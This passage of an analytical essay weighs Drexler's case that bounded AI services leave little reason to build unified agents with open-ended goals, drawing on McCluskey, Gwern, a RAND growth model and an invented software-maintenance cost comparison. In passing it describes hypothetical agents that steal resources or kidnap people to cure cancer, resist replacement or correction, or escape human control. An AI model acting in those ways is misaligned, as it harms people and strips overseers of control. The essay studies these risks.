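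The claim has more content when it is about a world that already has comprehensive services. In section 29, Drexler notes that earlier writers usually imagined people facing a superintelligent agent without comparable AI of their own. He expects services to reach that level first, so that people could ask superintelligent advisers and security systems for help. Bostrom had described "superpowers" that would let an agent overcome all opposition, and Drexler replies that no agent would have them in a world where others were about as capable. A unified agent would probably add little value in such a world, since its owner could get almost anything it might supply from existing services. Nobody can test this claim yet, and it doesn't cover what people will gain from unified agents in the years before services become comprehensive.

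In his review of the report, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey was not convinced that services would come first. He found it plausible that relatively responsible organizations would develop comprehensive services well before anyone could build equally powerful AI of another kind, but he called this one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Drexler estimates in section 40 that existing supercomputers may match the basic capacity of the human brain. McCluskey worried that, if so, many groups could attempt human-level AI. He thought a company like Google might be satisfied with services, while a poorly funded start-up might be more tempted to gamble on a unified agent.

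The cost of training large models has made a small group less likely to be the first to train a very capable one. But a small group can build an open-ended system without training a model, because anyone who can pay to use a general model can write a loop like the shop owner's.

McCluskey compared the choice between services and unified agents with an earlier choice in nanotechnology, about how to manufacture things molecule by molecule. Drexler had first described doing this with machines that copy themselves. He later recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself, because of fears that the copying might get out of control. McCluskey thought most developers would clearly prefer the factories, which were safer and had few disadvantages. He found the incentives less clear in AI, where it is harder to tell whether the dangerous option has benefits.

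### Gwern's case for agents

In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the writer Gwern had argued that agents have large benefits. He was criticizing a proposal to make AI safe by having it only answer questions and make predictions, while people took all the actions. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI.

He argued that agents would be better at acting, since a person who has to approve and carry out each step is slow and expensive. He also argued that they would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to look something up or run a program. Companies that used only tools would therefore lose to companies that used agents.

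Coding agents such as Cursor's Composer support much of Gwern's argument, since they do searching and editing that a program that only answered questions would leave to the user. But each request Composer works on has an end. The benefits Gwern describes come from choosing actions, which an agent can do within a bounded task. Drexler accepts bounded agents, so Gwern is mostly arguing against a position Drexler doesn't hold. Gwern's point that human approval is slow does apply to Drexler's position, because Drexler's safeguards often require people to choose among options or approve a plan.

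In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much economic growth could depend on removing people from the work. He modelled two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can replace them, and owners can copy it as needed. Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points faster each year, and its economy was three to four times as large by 2045.

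A minority of simulations with very high growth raised these averages. The median difference in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which would make Agent World only about two thirds larger after 20 years. In about 2 per cent of simulations, Tool World grew faster.

Sytsma cites Gwern's argument and says his own results highlight the economic incentives for autonomous AI. As he acknowledges, the result is unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by how fast the human population grows. He also assumed that developers had solved safety and alignment (making AI pursue what people intend) in Agent World. More importantly for Drexler's claim, the two worlds differ in whether AI can replace people, not in how long its goals last. AI workers that completed one bounded task after another would also remove the human bottleneck. The figures suggest that having people direct every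 step could be very expensive, but they don't show any benefit from open-ended goals.

### Long projects, competition and human direction

A unified agent might do better on a long project because it could keep track of the whole project from start to finish. It might help a company beat its competitors by acting before their managers had decided what to do. It might also save people the work of choosing and explaining each task.

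In section 27, Drexler replies to the argument from competition by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects competition to favour direct control by AI in tactical matters, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, because speed is so important there. In strategic matters, the quality of the decision matters more, and people usually have time to consider it. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose one on instinct. People can also approve a rapid response in advance. American nuclear strategy, for example, was planned over decades but provides for an immediate counterstrike.

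This is a good answer to the claim that competition in speed would force people to give up strategic decisions. An AI system can also act quickly without having an open-ended goal. A share-trading program, for example, can have a fixed sum to invest, a limit on losses and an instruction to sell everything by the end of the day.

The answer is less convincing about cost. A president can find time for a few important choices, but a company may face hundreds of moderately important ones every day. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. If the chief executive in Ngo's example keeps that authority but adds nothing to the decisions, a competitor could save money by managing without one.

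In section 28, Drexler uses medical research as an example of a long project. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer and might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to assign "cure cancer" as a single task, because medical research already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. AI systems could do and coordinate these jobs while people kept control of funding, experiments on living subjects and treatment. Laws and professional rules usually require human oversight of such work anyway, and AI could help with that oversight by describing how each proposal would affect people.

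McCluskey thought this would probably delay a cure by hours to months, because people would have to check the parts. He expected most people to accept that delay in return for less risk. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use a unified agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year, so if a cure would have saved all of them, each month of delay would mean about 800,000 more deaths. But only delay beyond what a unified agent would need counts against services. A unified agent would also have to test its cure on patients, unless it skipped the tests, which is one of the things people want to prevent. The delay also comes from human checking, not from bounded goals. Researchers could give a bounded agent two years and a fixed budget to develop one treatment, and let it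 work for months without asking permission.

### Maintaining a company's software

Suppose a company runs a program that customers use to book hotel rooms, and about 400 faults a year prevent some bookings from going through. Employees could report each fault to an AI agent, which repairs it and stops. Alternatively, the company could give the agent a standing instruction to "keep the booking system working". Both arrangements use the same model, tools and permissions.

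Each fault costs $50 an hour in lost bookings. Employees, who cost $60 an hour, take an average of ten hours to notice and report a fault, partly because many faults occur at night. They spend 15 minutes writing each report and 15 minutes checking each repair. The agent with the standing objective tests the system every 12 minutes, so it notices a fault after six minutes on average, and employees only have to check the repairs.

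A third possibility is that a timer starts a new bounded task every 12 minutes, with instructions to test the booking system, repair any fault within an hour using no more than $20 of computing, and stop. We can suppose an employee spends 40 hours a year keeping these instructions up to date.

| Annual cost | Employees report faults | Standing objective | Timer and bounded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
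| Bookings lost before work begins | $200,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Reporting faults and checking repairs | $12,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Updating the instructions | None | None | $2,400 |
| Total | $212,000 | $8,000 | $10,400 |

The standing objective saves $204,000 a year compared with waiting for employees to report faults, and the timer saves about 99 per cent of that. Almost all the benefit comes from starting work without waiting for a person, which a bounded service can also do.

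The standing objective also helps when a problem isn't on anybody's list. For example, the agent might notice that the database is running out of space and move the records before anything fails. Suppose this foresight is worth $50,000 a year. The company could get most of that value by ordering a review every three months, in which an AI service proposes improvements and a manager chooses among them. If each review takes five hours of the manager's time, the reviews cost $1,200 a year. Improvements also wait about six weeks on average, which costs roughly another $6,000 a year.

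Altogether, the standing objective is worth about $10,000 a year more than the timer and the reviews, while each arrangement saves the company roughly $250,000. The figures are invented, and lists and quarterly reviews would work much less well for a company whose needs changed every week. But the example shows how services could be slightly worse at equal cost and still leave little reason to accept a serious risk.

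Even the $10,000 doesn't require an open-ended goal. Like the shop owner, the company could set a budget and an end date, such as 31 December, and the agent would still look for problems and choose its own tasks. If it really placed no value on anything after December, it would have no reason to stop the company from replacing it in January. The company could renew the arrangement each year, but if developers trained the agent on whether customers renewed, they would be rewarding results beyond the end of the contract.

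An open-ended goal would affect decisions about investments that pay off later. Suppose that rewriting the program would cost $30,000 and save $10,000 a year. An agent whose goal covered only the current year would count this as a $20,000 loss, while one whose goal covered the indefinite future would expect to break even after three years and profit after that. But the company also has an interest in future profits, and can order the rewrite as a separate task when a review recommends it. However, if the company lets a program approve every recommendation that is expected to increase profit, it will have built an open-ended loop like the shop owner's.

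The tests of AI shopkeepers don't provide this comparison, because every competitor had the same kind of objective. A fair test would have one model run the same business twice, once with a standing objective and once with dated tasks and regular reviews, and count the cost of supervision and damage each time.

### Goals and agents that the argument leaves out

In section 19.6, Drexler says it is hard to identify bounded human goals that people could achieve more easily without services. He contrasts these with "explicitly world-optimizing" goals, but doesn't make the same claim about them. Some people and organizations have such goals. For example, a government may want to stay militarily ahead of its rivals forever, or a charity's founder may want it to reduce poverty as much as possible long after she is dead.

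The founder can't order services after her death, and her trustees may gradually adopt other aims. An agent that permanently shared her goal would keep pursuing it, which services under the trustees' control might not do. That permanence would also make the agent dangerous if its goal were slightly wrong, since nobody could easily correct it. Someone with an open-ended goal could therefore have a practical reason to want a unified agent, even if building one would be unwise.

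Several of Drexler's passages are also specifically about unified agents that modify themselves. He opens section 12 by denying that there is a compelling reason to build "self-modifying AGI agents", and he asks in his overview whether "self-transforming agents" would be uniquely valuable. Customers would understandably prefer a stable product that its developers have tested, but an agent can pursue a standing objective without modifying itself, as Claudius did in Anthropic's shop.

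Drexler discusses fixed agents with open-ended goals mainly as a danger, so we can't judge from his argument against self-modification whether they would be worth having. Such agents avoid some of the disadvantages he relies on, since developers can test the model before release and build the rest of the agent from ordinary software. They are therefore cheaper and easier to sell than the AGI agent he describes, although their goals may be just as open-ended.

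### Whether people will build them anyway

The state of AI in 2019 gave some support to the forecast that few people will build unified agents. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) described Drexler as asking what would happen if future AI were much like current AI, only better, and gave Google Translate as an example. Alexander thought services could be safer and easier to control than general agents, and might help people deal with agents that went wrong, but he was still concerned about malicious users.

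Someone extrapolating from existing AI in 2019 would have predicted better translators and image recognizers, whereas someone doing the same in 2026 would start from general models that can work as agents for hours at a time. Google Translate was both specialized and bounded, so no one could tell from it which of these features would last.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are trying to make AI more like an agent because users want this and it makes business sense. This is strong evidence against a forecast that companies will build only passive tools, but weaker evidence that they will build unified agents, because a customer who wants an agent to book a holiday or repair a program still wants the job to end.

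McCluskey described how developers might move towards longer-term goals in small steps. Even software with a limited job often needs memory, which he thought made it harder to judge whether a goal was narrow. His examples were the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, whose designers have a reason to include long-term goals because an assistant that learns a customer's wishes now can serve that customer better later. He could imagine them doing this within the services model, but also in a way that made the assistants act much more like agents with their own goals.

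Drexler expects somebody to build AGI unless others prevent it. He thinks scientific curiosity and a long-standing ambition to create human-like AI will motivate people even if AGI has little practical value. He considers military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare stronger motives, but argues that none of these in itself calls for an AGI agent. If he is right, fewer people will try to build one, and they may be in less of a hurry.

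That would reduce the danger but not remove it, since a single agent could do great harm. Drexler therefore relies on protective services, and suggests in section 29 that people could give these services far more resources than the agent has. The claim of little value supports this plan because it gives people a reason to wait until the defences are ready, but it can't ensure that everyone waits.

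*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that people who can build well-behaved general AI can probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents, whether or not that AI is made partly of services. The danger is therefore not an objection to research on services in particular. This is a fair defence of Drexler's recommendation, but it also means that choosing services would not protect people from those who chose to build agents instead.

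McCluskey was around 50 per cent confident that the services model, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He added that if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, it would be a sign that the risks were high and that something was wrong with the services model.

The sign would be useful only if developers could recognize a broad goal. McCluskey expected them to agree on the cases that matter, though Drexler sees no clear dividing line. The sign could also come late, because developers might already depend on systems with open-ended goals by the time anyone could show that bounded systems had fallen behind.
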